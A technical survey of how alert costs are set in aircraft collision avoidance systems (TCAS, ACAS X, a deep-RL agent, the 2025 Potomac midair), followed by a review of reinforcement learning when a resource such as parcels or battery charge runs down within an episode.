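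## Alert costs in aircraft collision avoidance

Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-documented case of engineers assigning an explicit penalty to alerts. They already had a working system built from hand-written rules, so they could run it and the new system through the same simulated encounters and count the alerts and near collisions for each.

### TCAS and its rules

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is designed to prevent collisions when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have failed. The US Congress made it compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, and large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide now carry it. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and works out their positions from the replies. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots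 to look for it. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The alert costs in this section apply to resolution advisories.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the rules TCAS uses. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both the time and the distance are small, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after five seconds to allow for the pilot's reaction. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation. Many other rules deal with sensor errors, unexpected pilot behaviour, and when to strengthen or reverse an instruction.

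Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply. But it can also issue unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic. When an aircraft is climbing to level off 1,000 feet below another, a straight-line projection of its path continues through the other's altitude.

In more than four years of US monitoring data, 51% of resolution advisories came when pilots were staying 500 feet above or below other traffic by sight. Another 15% came in airport traffic circuits, 12% on approaches to parallel runways, and 6% when controllers were keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart. Kochenderfer and colleagues conclude that in some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

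Reducing these alerts by editing the rules proved difficult. Katz and colleagues explain that any change to a rule or threshold can affect both collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

### A price list for alerts

In 2011, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced the rules with a Markov decision process and solved it by dynamic programming. Their system can stay silent or tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. After that, it can withdraw the instruction, reverse it, or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. It minimises the expected total of these costs:

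| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near collision | 1 |
| Alert | 0.001 |
| Strengthening an alert | 0.009 |
| Reversing an alert | 0.01 |
| Each time step without an alert | −0.0001 |

A near collision, or conflict, occurs when the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its cost is a safety cost, and the next three costs are action costs. One near collision has the same cost as 1,000 alerts or 100 reversals. If nothing else changes, an alert is therefore worthwhile when it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.1 percentage points.

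The negative cost in the last row is a small reward for each time step without an alert. It encourages the system to end an alert once the danger has passed, and the lost reward grows with the length of the alert. With one-second steps, a 14-second alert loses 0.0014 in rewards, which is more than the alert cost itself, assuming the system incurs that cost only once per alert.

The model assumes that both aircraft accelerate at random, and that pilots take five seconds to respond to a first instruction and three seconds to respond to later ones. It needs seven variables, and a single table covering all of them would take up more than a terabyte. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoided this by assuming that the system's instructions affect only vertical motion. One table gives the expected cost $J_k$ of each action if the aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally in exactly $k$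 seconds. A second table gives the probability $D_k$ that they will. In flight, the system combines the two:

$$J(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{39} D_k(s_u)\,J_k(s_c,a) + D_{\text{later}}(s_u)\,J_{\text{later}}(s_c,a)$$

Here $s_c$ describes the vertical motion, $s_u$ describes the horizontal motion, and "later" covers every case beyond 39 seconds. The two tables take up about 500 megabytes, and a single processor core computed them in under four minutes.

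They illustrate the result with one simulated encounter. After 17 seconds, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Tell the pilot to descend | 0.00928 |
| Stay silent for now | 0.00972 |
| Tell the pilot to climb | 0.0113 |

On this scale, 0.01 is equivalent to a 1% chance of a near collision. The system tells the pilot to descend, but that alert rates only 0.00044 better than staying silent. The margin is small because the system could stay silent now and still alert a second later.

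Because the system can wait and still alert later, raising the alert cost by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the cost of alerting now but also adds about $p\,\delta$ to the cost of waiting, where $p$ is the probability that the system would alert later. If $p$ were one half, raising the alert cost from 0.001 to about 0.0019 would be enough to make the system wait.

In the simulation, the other aircraft then started to descend faster. Three seconds after its first alert, the system reversed its instruction to a climb, even though a reversal has ten times the cost of an alert. The aircraft passed 342 feet apart horizontally and 595 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted 13 seconds earlier with an instruction to climb. It later reversed this to a descent and then strengthened the descent instruction. The aircraft passed 44 feet apart vertically, which counts as a near collision.

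### When waiting is best

Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the optimal policy sometimes delays the alert when two aircraft in level flight are heading towards each other at the same height. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because the situation seems to call for an early alert. If one aircraft is already slightly higher, sending it higher still is a safe choice. But when both are at the same height, the system can't yet predict whether the other aircraft will drift up or down, so an instruction to climb may send the pilot towards it.

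These costs determine when delaying an alert is worthwhile, an option with no equivalent in TCAS. Suppose an alert issued now has a 50% chance of pointing the wrong way and needing a reversal. Its expected cost is 0.006, made up of 0.001 for the alert and 0.005 for the possible reversal. If waiting a few seconds would reveal the right direction, the later alert would cost only 0.001. Waiting is then better as long as it adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the probability of a near collision. In some encounters, the aircraft will also drift far enough apart during the delay that no alert is needed.

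The optimal policy also does not alert when it is too late to help. In the 2011 model, pilots never respond within five seconds, so an alert less than five seconds before a collision incurs a cost without changing the outcome. Even a tiny alert cost therefore makes it optimal not to alert. This makes the policy sensitive to errors in the model, because some real pilots do respond within five seconds, and a late alert could help them avoid a collision. The model behind the later operational system allows for a wide range of response times, so its policy continues to alert closer to the moment of collision.

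### A million simulated encounters

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested their system and TCAS on a million simulated encounters. They tried three ways of forecasting when the aircraft would come close horizontally: a full probability distribution computed in advance, a distribution estimated in flight from 100 random samples, and a single best guess. The costs were the same for all three.

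| System | Near collisions | Alerts | Strengthenings | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 2 | 540,113 | 39,549 | 1,242 |
| Random samples | 11 | 400,457 | 37,975 | 747 |
| Single guess | 1 | 939,745 | 26,485 | 129 |
| TCAS | 101 | 994,640 | 45,969 | 193,582 |

With the full distribution, the system had a fiftieth as many near collisions as TCAS and 46% fewer alerts. The difference between one near collision and two could easily be chance. The difference in alerts between the single guess and the full distribution is far too large to be chance, and comes entirely from better information about the horizontal motion.

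With the designers' costs, and leaving out the small reward for not alerting, these counts give total costs of about 761 for random samples, 910 for the full distribution, 1,180 for the single guess and 3,445 for TCAS. Random samples therefore scored best, despite 11 near collisions. That was nine more than the full distribution, but with about 140,000 fewer alerts, or roughly 15,500 alerts avoided for each extra near collision. Under the designers' costs, avoiding 1,000 alerts is enough to justify an extra near collision. Anyone who prefers the full distribution because it is safer is implicitly assigning a much higher cost to near collisions, or a lower one to alerts.

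They also varied the alert cost from 0 to 1 and plotted the probability of a safe outcome against the probability of an alert. This "safety curve", like an ROC curve, shows a trade-off, in this case between fewer alerts and greater safety. They also plotted TCAS at its different sensitivity settings. The optimised system could match or exceed the safety of TCAS with far fewer alerts.

A designer can use the curve to find an alert cost that meets a required level of safety. Lagrange multiplier methods automate this search. But each point on the curve came from only 10,000 simulations, and TCAS had about one near collision per 10,000 encounters in the larger test, so the curve is too imprecise to compare systems at that level of safety. It is more informative at high alert costs, where near collisions are common enough to measure.

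The main weakness of these results is that the encounters came from the same model that the researchers had used to optimise their system. The simulated aircraft accelerated at random, as in that model, whereas TCAS projects their paths in straight lines. That mismatch may account for many of the 193,582 reversals. The simulation also started the aircraft almost head-on, about 40 seconds apart and on course to meet at nearly the same height. An alert rate of 99% in such encounters is weak evidence about nuisance alerts in everyday traffic. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos call for tests with more realistic encounters.

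### From the model to ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded the development of this approach into the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a replacement for TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe much broader tests, which used recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters, a statistical model of US air traffic built from radar data, simulations of specific procedures, and encounters designed to be unusually difficult. TCAS had alerted in every recorded encounter, so the recordings don't include ordinary situations in which only ACAS X would alert.

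The team tested and adjusted the system over six rounds. It looked at more than the number of alerts, because some alerts disrupt a flight much more than others. In one recorded encounter, TCAS told the pilots to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then told them to climb instead. ACAS X only told them not to descend, which they probably did not intend to do.

Overall, the article reports 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. It also gives counts by type of encounter:

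| Type of encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |
| Other | 36,792 | 29,144 | −21% |
| Total | 88,474 | 58,549 | −34% |

The counts imply a total reduction of 34%, so the 40% may come from a different set of encounters. The article gives the increase on parallel approaches as 38%, which is close to the 37% in the table.

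The article also gives inconsistent safety figures. It reports in one place that ACAS X reduces collision risk by 47%, and in another that it improves safety by 54%. The risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it, was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. That is a reduction of about 46%, close to the first figure. The second appears to be a mistake, because 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remains.

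Alerts increased on parallel approaches because the model behind ACAS X didn't include this procedure. Aircraft landing side by side are close together, but they are dangerous only if someone makes a mistake. The model assumed that the neighbouring aircraft might turn or change height at any moment, which made an alert worth its cost. Raising the alert cost would have reduced alerts everywhere, including where they were needed. Kochenderfer and colleagues instead proposed treating aircraft on a neighbouring approach differently from other traffic, possibly using extra information from the other aircraft.

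Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month process of setting the costs, in which the developers alternated between simulating the system and adjusting it, by hand or with an automatic optimiser. They also mention methods for inferring the preferred balance between safety and alerts from the choices of regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations.

ACAS X also adds a second set of costs to the values in its table during flight, to cover requirements that are hard to build into the decision process. For example, a large cost prevents an instruction that conflicts with one the other aircraft has already received, and another cost discourages instructions to descend close to the ground.

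### Training a neural network on the same task

ACAS X uses separate tables for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres because a combined table would take up terabytes. A neural network could cover both at once. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) trains such a network with a form of deep Q-learning. At each step, the network selects one of nine combinations of a vertical action (climb, descend or neither) and a horizontal action (left, right or neither).

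The reward subtracts 1 for a near collision and smaller amounts for each step with an alert, for reversing an alert and for stopping one. The penalty for stopping an alert keeps the agent from getting around the reversal penalty. Without it, an agent that had told the pilot to climb could stop the alert for one step and then tell the pilot to descend, which wouldn't count as a reversal. The pilot would still get contradictory instructions, with a confusing pause in between.

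An earlier version of the agent had performed worse than ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant for uncrewed aircraft, partly because nobody had properly optimised its costs. Cone and colleagues used a surrogate optimiser to tune them. Training and testing an agent takes hours, so the optimiser builds a statistical approximation, quick to compute, of how the results depend on the costs. It uses this approximation to choose the next set of costs to try, then updates the approximation with the results.

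For each set of costs, they trained three networks from different random starting points and kept the best. They judged the agents by their rates of near collisions, alerts and reversals, using ACAS Xu as the target. If $R$ is an agent's rate divided by the target, the penalty for that measure is

$$S = \frac{R^2 - 1}{2}$$

An agent with twice the target rate gets a penalty of 1.5, while one with half the target rate gains only 0.375. The formula therefore favours agents that come close to all three targets over agents that do very well on one and badly on another. The final weights were 0.05 for near collisions, 0.80 for alerts and 0.15 for reversals. Cone and colleagues chose a weight for near collisions that was surprisingly low for a safety system because many of the trained agents alerted in nearly every encounter.

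They suggest that training on so many dangerous encounters made the agents overcautious, which would explain this excess. About 40% of training encounters would have ended in a near collision if the agent had done nothing, compared with about 1% of the first 50,000 encounters in a large collection modelled on real radar data.

The optimiser tried 147 sets of costs, some of which gave inconsistent results. With an alert cost of about 0.00001, three networks alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. The optimiser kept returning to such regions because it wrongly treated the variation as a sign that they needed more exploration. The researchers therefore overrode some of its choices and picked promising costs by hand.

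The best stable set changed the costs considerably:

| Cost | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Each step with an alert | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| Reversal | 0.05 | 0.0869 |
| Ceasing an alert | 0.05 | 0.0130 |

Before tuning, an alert that lasted 20 steps and then ended cost 0.25 in total, ignoring discounting, so it was worthwhile only if it cut the probability of a near collision by more than 25 percentage points. After tuning, the same alert cost 0.027.

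The tuned costs also partly reopen the loophole. Before tuning, stopping an alert and restarting it in the other direction cost as much as a reversal. After tuning, the pause costs 0.013 and the reversal 0.0869, so the agent saves about 0.074 by pausing first. Cone and colleagues don't report how often the agent paused first. If they counted only direct switches as reversals, some of the improvement they measured could come from pauses.

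The final test gave these rates per encounter:

| System | Near collisions | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network before tuning | 0.0062 | 0.1604 | 0.0187 |
| Neural network after tuning | 0.0024 | 0.2164 | 0.0047 |
| ACAS Xu | 0.00098 | 0.1946 | 0.0029 |

Tuning cut near collisions by 61% and reversals by 75%, while alerts rose by 35%. The tuned network still had more than twice as many near collisions as ACAS Xu, and more alerts and reversals. The final test used the same encounters as the tuning, so the network might do somewhat worse on new ones. The reward also did not penalize opening with a combined instruction, such as turning right and descending, and the network sometimes did this where a single manoeuvre would be a better first step.

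### ACAS X in 2026 and alerts near the ground

ACAS X has approved standards but has barely entered service. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes the delay. The standards for ACAS Xa, the version for large aeroplanes, were ready in 2018, but European regulators didn't recognise them until March 2025. Boeing and Airbus wouldn't install a system they couldn't certify in Europe. By January 2026, no ACAS Xa system was in operation. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers can keep producing the existing ones.

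The NTSB also cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS. The 2012 prototype improved safety more and reduced alerts less. A higher alert cost in ACAS Xa would produce this kind of difference, but the studies may have used different encounters, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

On January 29, 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the impact but no resolution advisory, because TCAS blocks resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground during descent and below 1,100 feet during climb. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone.

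*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, describes the altitude limits as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. When engineers set the limits, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger resolution advisories in landing aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these nuisance alerts easier to prevent, but according to the NTSB, nobody adjusted the limits.

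ACAS Xa has the same limits, so it wouldn't have issued a resolution advisory either, but its traffic advisory would have come about 8 seconds earlier. At the NTSB's request, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with different settings, running each at least 100 times with small variations in the position data. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed resolution advisories after five seconds. Allowing resolution advisories down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 65% with TCAS and by more than 90% with ACAS Xa.

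A complete block prevents alerts however great the danger, while a high alert cost still allows those that reduce the risk enough. If the designers had instead raised the alert cost near the ground to 0.1, a hundred times its value in the 2011 list of costs, the system would still have alerted whenever doing so cut the probability of a near collision by more than 10 percentage points. In an encounter as dangerous as this one, the simulated benefit would easily have exceeded that threshold.

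Some limits near the ground are still necessary, since an instruction to descend at 300 feet could cause a crash. Deciding where to set them requires knowing how many nuisance alerts lower limits would cause during ordinary landings, when pilots are busy and have little room to manoeuvre. The simulations covered only one accident, so they don't measure this.

In the same accident, the air traffic controllers' separate alert for aircraft getting too close had the opposite problem. Controllers told investigators that it sounded often, and it is audible in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the last 30 minutes before the collision. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts, and warns that high rates may lead controllers to respond poorly to critical ones. In this case, the controller responded about six seconds after the alert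 began, but the delay isn't clear evidence of alarm fatigue, since it was partly because he was finishing a transmission to another helicopter.

The NTSB lists the limits of both aircraft's warning systems as a contributing factor. It attributes the accident mainly to a helicopter route that ran too close to a runway approach and to heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

In April 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act in response to the collision. AVI-GO's *ALERT Act Passes House; Business Jet Operators Temporarily Exempt from Mandatory Retrofit* (2026) reports that the bill would require ACAS X on large jets and on regional aircraft with 30 or more seats, along with equipment to receive the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Its prospects in the Senate were uncertain at the time. Installing ACAS Xa with its current altitude limits would not close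 the gap near the ground. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA evaluate lower limits and, if they prove safe, require airlines to update their aircraft.

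## Exploring while a resource runs down

Some agents can take their most important action only a fixed number of times, unlike a collision avoidance system, which can't run out of alerts. A delivery robot with four parcels can unload only four times on each trip. If it unloads all four in the first few seconds of every training episode, it never learns what happens when it unloads one in the right place.

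### Running out too early

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2022) named this problem resource-restricted reinforcement learning in *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts each episode with a full supply of some resource and can't replenish it until the next episode. It can see how much is left but has to learn how much each action uses. Once the supply is gone, actions that need it are unavailable.

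The cap of ten alerts in the 100-step example has the same structure, except that the agent in that example knew how much an alert would save at each step. Here the agent has to use the resource to find out where it helps.

The main illustration is Delivery Mountain Car. A car with a weak engine starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to reach the top. It carries ten units of goods and can unload up to one unit per step. Each unit unloaded at the top earns 100 points, and unloading anywhere else earns nothing.

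Wang and colleagues trained three standard agents on this task: PPO, SAC, and SAC with a surprise bonus, which they call Surprise. During the first 200,000 steps of training, all three learned to drive to the top, but they had already unloaded everything low on the hill. The table shows how long the goods lasted, with the new method, RAEB, for comparison:

| Agent | Average steps before the goods ran out |
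|---|---|
| PPO | 19.7 |
| Surprise | 25.8 |
| SAC | 72.7 |
| RAEB | 118.3 |

A car that unloaded a random amount between zero and one unit at every step would run out after about 21 steps. PPO did no better, and Surprise did only slightly better. The Surprise agent struggled to beat a random agent when it started with few goods, but its score improved when Wang and colleagues gave it more.

Part of the trouble is probably that the amount to unload is a continuous action, so the car rarely unloads exactly nothing. A switching policy like LICRA's could fix that, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one. Switching might not be enough on its own, because in their walking-robot tasks the robot only chooses whether to unload a whole unit, and choosing at random with equal odds would still use up four units in eight steps on average.

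### The resource-aware exploration bonus

RAEB, the resource-aware exploration bonus, multiplies a novelty bonus by a factor that shrinks as the resource runs down. The agent learns from the reward

$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} + \beta\, g(I(s))\, b(s,a), \qquad g(I) = \frac{I + \alpha}{I_{\max} + \alpha}$$

Here $I$ is the amount left, $I_{\max}$ is the amount at the start of the episode, and $g$ is the resource-aware coefficient. The constant $\alpha$ sets how far the coefficient falls. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.25\,I_{\max}$ for goods and $\alpha = 2.5\,I_{\max}$ for electricity:

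| Share of the resource left | Coefficient for goods | Coefficient for electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The milder setting suits electricity because a robot can't explore without using some. If a task has several independent resources, their coefficients are multiplied together.

RAEB is based on the idea that an agent with more of the resource can reach more future states. A car with ten units left can still get to any situation in which it has nine, but it cannot then return to having ten. The bonus therefore favours new states in which the agent has plenty of the resource left.

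In effect, RAEB adds a temporary penalty for using the resource. For example, suppose a robot has four parcels, $\beta = 0.25$ and a discount factor of 0.99, and every step of a long episode brings a surprise of 1 point. Unloading one parcel lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.8 for the rest of the episode, so the robot loses about 5 points in future bonuses. If it has learned enough for the average surprise to fall to 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.5 points, whereas an action cost set by the designer would stay the same. While the penalty is 5 points, though, the robot has a reason to withhold a parcel from any delivery worth less than 5 points.

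For $b$, Wang and colleagues use surprise, defined as how far the true distribution of next states differs from the prediction of a model that the agent trains as it goes. They can't compute this exactly because the true distribution is unknown. Instead they use

$$b(s,a) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\phi(s' \mid s,a)\big]$$

where $p_\phi$ is the model's probability density for the state that actually followed.

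The exact measure is never negative, but this approximation can be when states are continuous, which matters more for RAEB than for an ordinary surprise bonus. If the next state is a single number that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model predicts this perfectly, the average bonus is −0.88. With no goods left, the coefficient of 0.2 shrinks that to −0.18, so the agent would be better off without its goods. A designer can prevent this by clipping or shifting the bonus to keep it above zero.

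### Nine simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues tested RAEB with three simulated bodies: the car, a two-dimensional running robot called a half-cheetah, and a four-legged robot called an ant. Each body had three tasks, nine in all: delivering goods, reaching a destination on limited electricity, and doing both. The agents didn't know where the destination was.

In the electric tasks, an action $a$ used $0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2$ units of charge. The battery held twice as much charge as a trained Surprise agent had needed in the same task without a limit. Reaching the destination earned 100 points plus up to 100 more for unused charge.

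RAEB did significantly better than the other methods on several of the nine tasks. The most detailed figures are for Delivery Ant, where the robot carries four units and earns 100 points for unloading one at the destination, which ends the episode:

| Method | What it adds to the task reward | Training steps | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAEB | Surprise times the resource-aware coefficient | 100,000 | 11.13 |
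| Lagrangian | Penalty on the resource used | 1,000,000 | 5.65 |
| SAC | No novelty bonus or resource penalty | 1,000,000 | 2.15 |
| Surprise | Prediction error | 1,000,000 | 1.25 |
| SimHash | Visit counts | 1,000,000 | 0.20 |
| JDRX | Information gain | 1,000,000 | 0.10 |
| NovelD | Novelty measured with a random network | 1,000,000 | 0.10 |

RAEB scored about twice as high as the best alternative with a tenth of the training, which is the basis for Wang and colleagues' claim that it improves efficiency by up to an order of magnitude. But the robot still failed most of the time. Its return of 11.13 corresponds to roughly one successful delivery in nine episodes, compared with about one in 18 for the best alternative.

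The Lagrangian method did better than all four ordinary exploration bonuses, although it has no novelty bonus. On this task, discouraging waste seems to have helped more than rewarding novelty. The scores are so low that the ranking of the weaker methods means little.

All the agents could see how much of the resource was left, so RAEB's advantage didn't come from extra information. It also didn't depend on tuning $\alpha$ and $\beta$ carefully. Average performance on Delivery Ant and Electric Ant was similar for $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and for a wide range of $\alpha$.

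Wang and colleagues also plotted where the car unloaded its goods. PPO, SAC and Surprise kept unloading in the same few situations, while RAEB spread its attempts over more of the hill, which is what the bonus was meant to achieve. All of this evidence comes from simulated tasks that the researchers designed to have a scarce resource.

### Multiplying or adding

A simpler design would add a separate reward for having some of the resource left:

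$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} + \beta\, b(s,a) + c\,\frac{I(s)+\alpha}{I_{\max}+\alpha}$$

Wang and colleagues tested this with and without the surprise term. On Delivery Ant, neither version did better than random actions. On Electric Ant, both did worse than RAEB.

Addition rewards the agent for hoarding. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that keeps all its goods collects about $100c$ points over a long episode. A delivery earns 100 points and ends the episode, so if $c$ is greater than about 1, the best policy is never to deliver. If $c$ is 0.01, the difference between keeping everything and having nothing left is only 0.8 points, which a modest surprise bonus can easily outweigh. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the version with surprise was very sensitive to its settings.

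Multiplying avoids the need to match the two scales. If the surprise values double, the incentive to save goods doubles too. When nothing surprising is left to find, the agent gets no reward for saving its supply.

RAEB needed both the coefficient and surprise in these tests. Without the coefficient, the agent sought novelty but used up its goods. Removing surprise left it with a reason to save the goods but no reason to look for a place to use them. On Delivery Ant, both reduced versions struggled to beat random actions.

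### What the regret bound covers

Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version of RAEB. It concerns regret, the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Over $K$ episodes,

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^*(s_k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_k)\big)$$

where $s_k$ is the starting state of episode $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the agent's policy at the time.

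The proof builds on an existing form of Q-learning for problems small enough to store in a table. That algorithm adds a bonus to each update, which shrinks as the agent gains experience of the action. Wang and colleagues multiply the bonus by a weight $w(s,a)$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_t)\,Q(s,a) + \eta_t\big[r + V(s') + w(s,a)\,b_t\big], \qquad b_t = C\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{t}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that point in the episode, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\iota$ is a logarithmic term and $C$ is a constant. If every weight lies between 1 and a maximum $w_{\max}$, then with high probability total regret after $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Four times as much experience then at most doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on average loss per step halves.

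RAEB's coefficient doesn't meet this condition as it stands, because it is at most 1. The lower limit is needed because the unweighted bonus is just large enough to keep the agent's estimates above the true values, which stops the agent from abandoning a good action after a few unlucky results. Shrinking the bonus to a fifth of its size could remove that protection.

A designer can fix this by dividing the coefficient by its smallest value. For goods, the weights then run from 1 to 5, and for electricity from 1 to 1.4. The agent explores as much as before when its supply is empty, and more when it is full.

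The theorem gives no reason to expect that this helps. Wang and colleagues state the bound as

$$O\big(\sqrt{w_{\max}\,H^4 S A T \iota}\big)$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions. Their proof actually gives a slightly weaker result. It adds up terms that are each proportional to $w_{\max}$, so the factor should be $w_{\max}$ and not its square root. For goods, that makes the bound 5 times as large as for the unweighted bonus, instead of about 2.2 times. Either way, the bound is lowest when all the weights are 1, which means ignoring the resource.

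RAEB's true regret may be far below its upper bound, so a higher bound doesn't prove that it learns more slowly. But the theorem shows only that weighting the bonus does limited harm to learning, and it doesn't cover surprise bonuses or neural networks. The evidence for RAEB therefore has to come from the experiments.

### Bandits with knapsacks

Theorists understand simpler problems better. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses between several actions, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. Nothing else changes between choices. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) added a budget. Each choice uses up some amount of one or more resources, and the process stops when any of them runs out. One of the paper's examples is a shop with limited stock that tries different prices on a series of customers.

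In an ordinary bandit, a poor choice wastes one turn. With a budget, it also uses up resources the agent could have used later, and the agent can only estimate how much. The best policy is also harder to find, because it may be a mixture of arms. Suppose there are three resources with 100 units each, and three arms that each earn 1 point and use one unit of a different resource. An agent that plays only one arm earns 100 points before that arm's resource runs out, while an agent that rotates through all three earns 300.

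One of their two algorithms keeps a running price for each resource. It estimates rewards optimistically and consumption optimistically too, then chooses the arm with the best return for its cost. The prices play much the same role as Lagrange multipliers. With $m$ arms, a smallest budget of $B$ and a best achievable total reward of $\text{OPT}$, its regret is at most about

$$\sqrt{m\,\text{OPT}} + \text{OPT}\sqrt{m/B}$$

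leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

The formula shows how much a small budget hurts. Take ten arms and suppose the best policy earns 1 point per unit of budget:

| Budget | Approximate regret as a share of the best total |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 10 | No useful guarantee |

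With a budget of 10, the agent can try each arm only once on average, and in the worst case it loses a fixed share of what it could have earned. Wang and colleagues' ant has a smaller budget of four parcels, and it can learn only because it gets four new ones in each episode.

Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026) point out in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* that even a bandit policy with acceptable average consumption may exhaust its resources early, because consumption is random. They study agents that only have to reach a target level of reward. Their algorithm holds back part of the budget as a margin and mixes the null action into the policies it tests. If the target is achievable within the budget, the expected total shortfall stays below a constant however long the task lasts.

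### Budgets in full reinforcement learning

Two papers from 2020 extended these ideas to tasks with changing states. They differ in what the budget covers.

In *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020), one budget has to last for the whole of learning. The agent adds a bonus to its estimate of an unfamiliar action's reward and subtracts the same bonus from its estimate of what the action consumes. Unfamiliar actions therefore appear to give more reward and consume less than they probably do. This makes sense for finding good policies quickly, but it is the opposite of caution, because the agent learns that an action consumes a lot only by taking it and using up some of the budget.

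In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) give the agent a new budget in each episode, and the episode ends when the agent exceeds it. Wang and colleagues' electric robots are in almost exactly this situation. Chen and colleagues set out the problem two years before Wang and colleagues, who describe their own work as the first step in studying resources that can't be replenished within an episode.

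They solve this by making the remaining budget part of the state, as in the capped version of the 100-step example. The drawback is that this multiplies the number of states. With 100 possible budget levels, a standard algorithm's regret bound would be ten times as large, because it would learn about each level separately.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that an action's cost doesn't depend on how much budget remains. A robot that has learned what a jump uses on a full battery also knows what it will use on a nearly empty one. Their regret bound therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of budget levels. For $n$ resources it is roughly

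$$\sqrt{n H S A T}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. For a single resource, this is close to the best possible.

This algorithm plans over the whole episode with optimistic estimates, so it saves the resource whenever a later use looks more promising, without a special bonus for saving it. In principle, that makes a coefficient like RAEB's unnecessary. But the algorithm works only with tables, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of resources. RAEB is a rough substitute that works with neural networks and continuous movement.

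### Gliders that learn to soar

The idea of exploring less as a resource runs low is older than RAEB. *Learning to soar* (Chung, Lawrance and Sukkarieh, 2015) applied it to a simulated unpowered glider that had to learn to gain height in a column of rising air. The glider could learn something by trying an unfamiliar manoeuvre, but it might lose energy it needed to stay up.

The algorithm estimates the value of each action and the uncertainty of that estimate. It uses the uncertainty to predict how much the glider would learn from a sequence of actions, then balances this against the estimated value according to the available energy. With plenty of energy, the glider kept searching for better flight paths. When energy was low, it followed paths already predicted to gain height.

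A thesis on the same work, also called *Learning to soar*, reports that directing the glider towards uncertain actions made it learn faster, and that adjusting the balance to the available energy made it behave more cautiously.

By being cautious for a while, a glider can regain energy and then explore again. A delivery robot can't get its parcels back during the episode, so saving them helps only if the robot eventually uses them.

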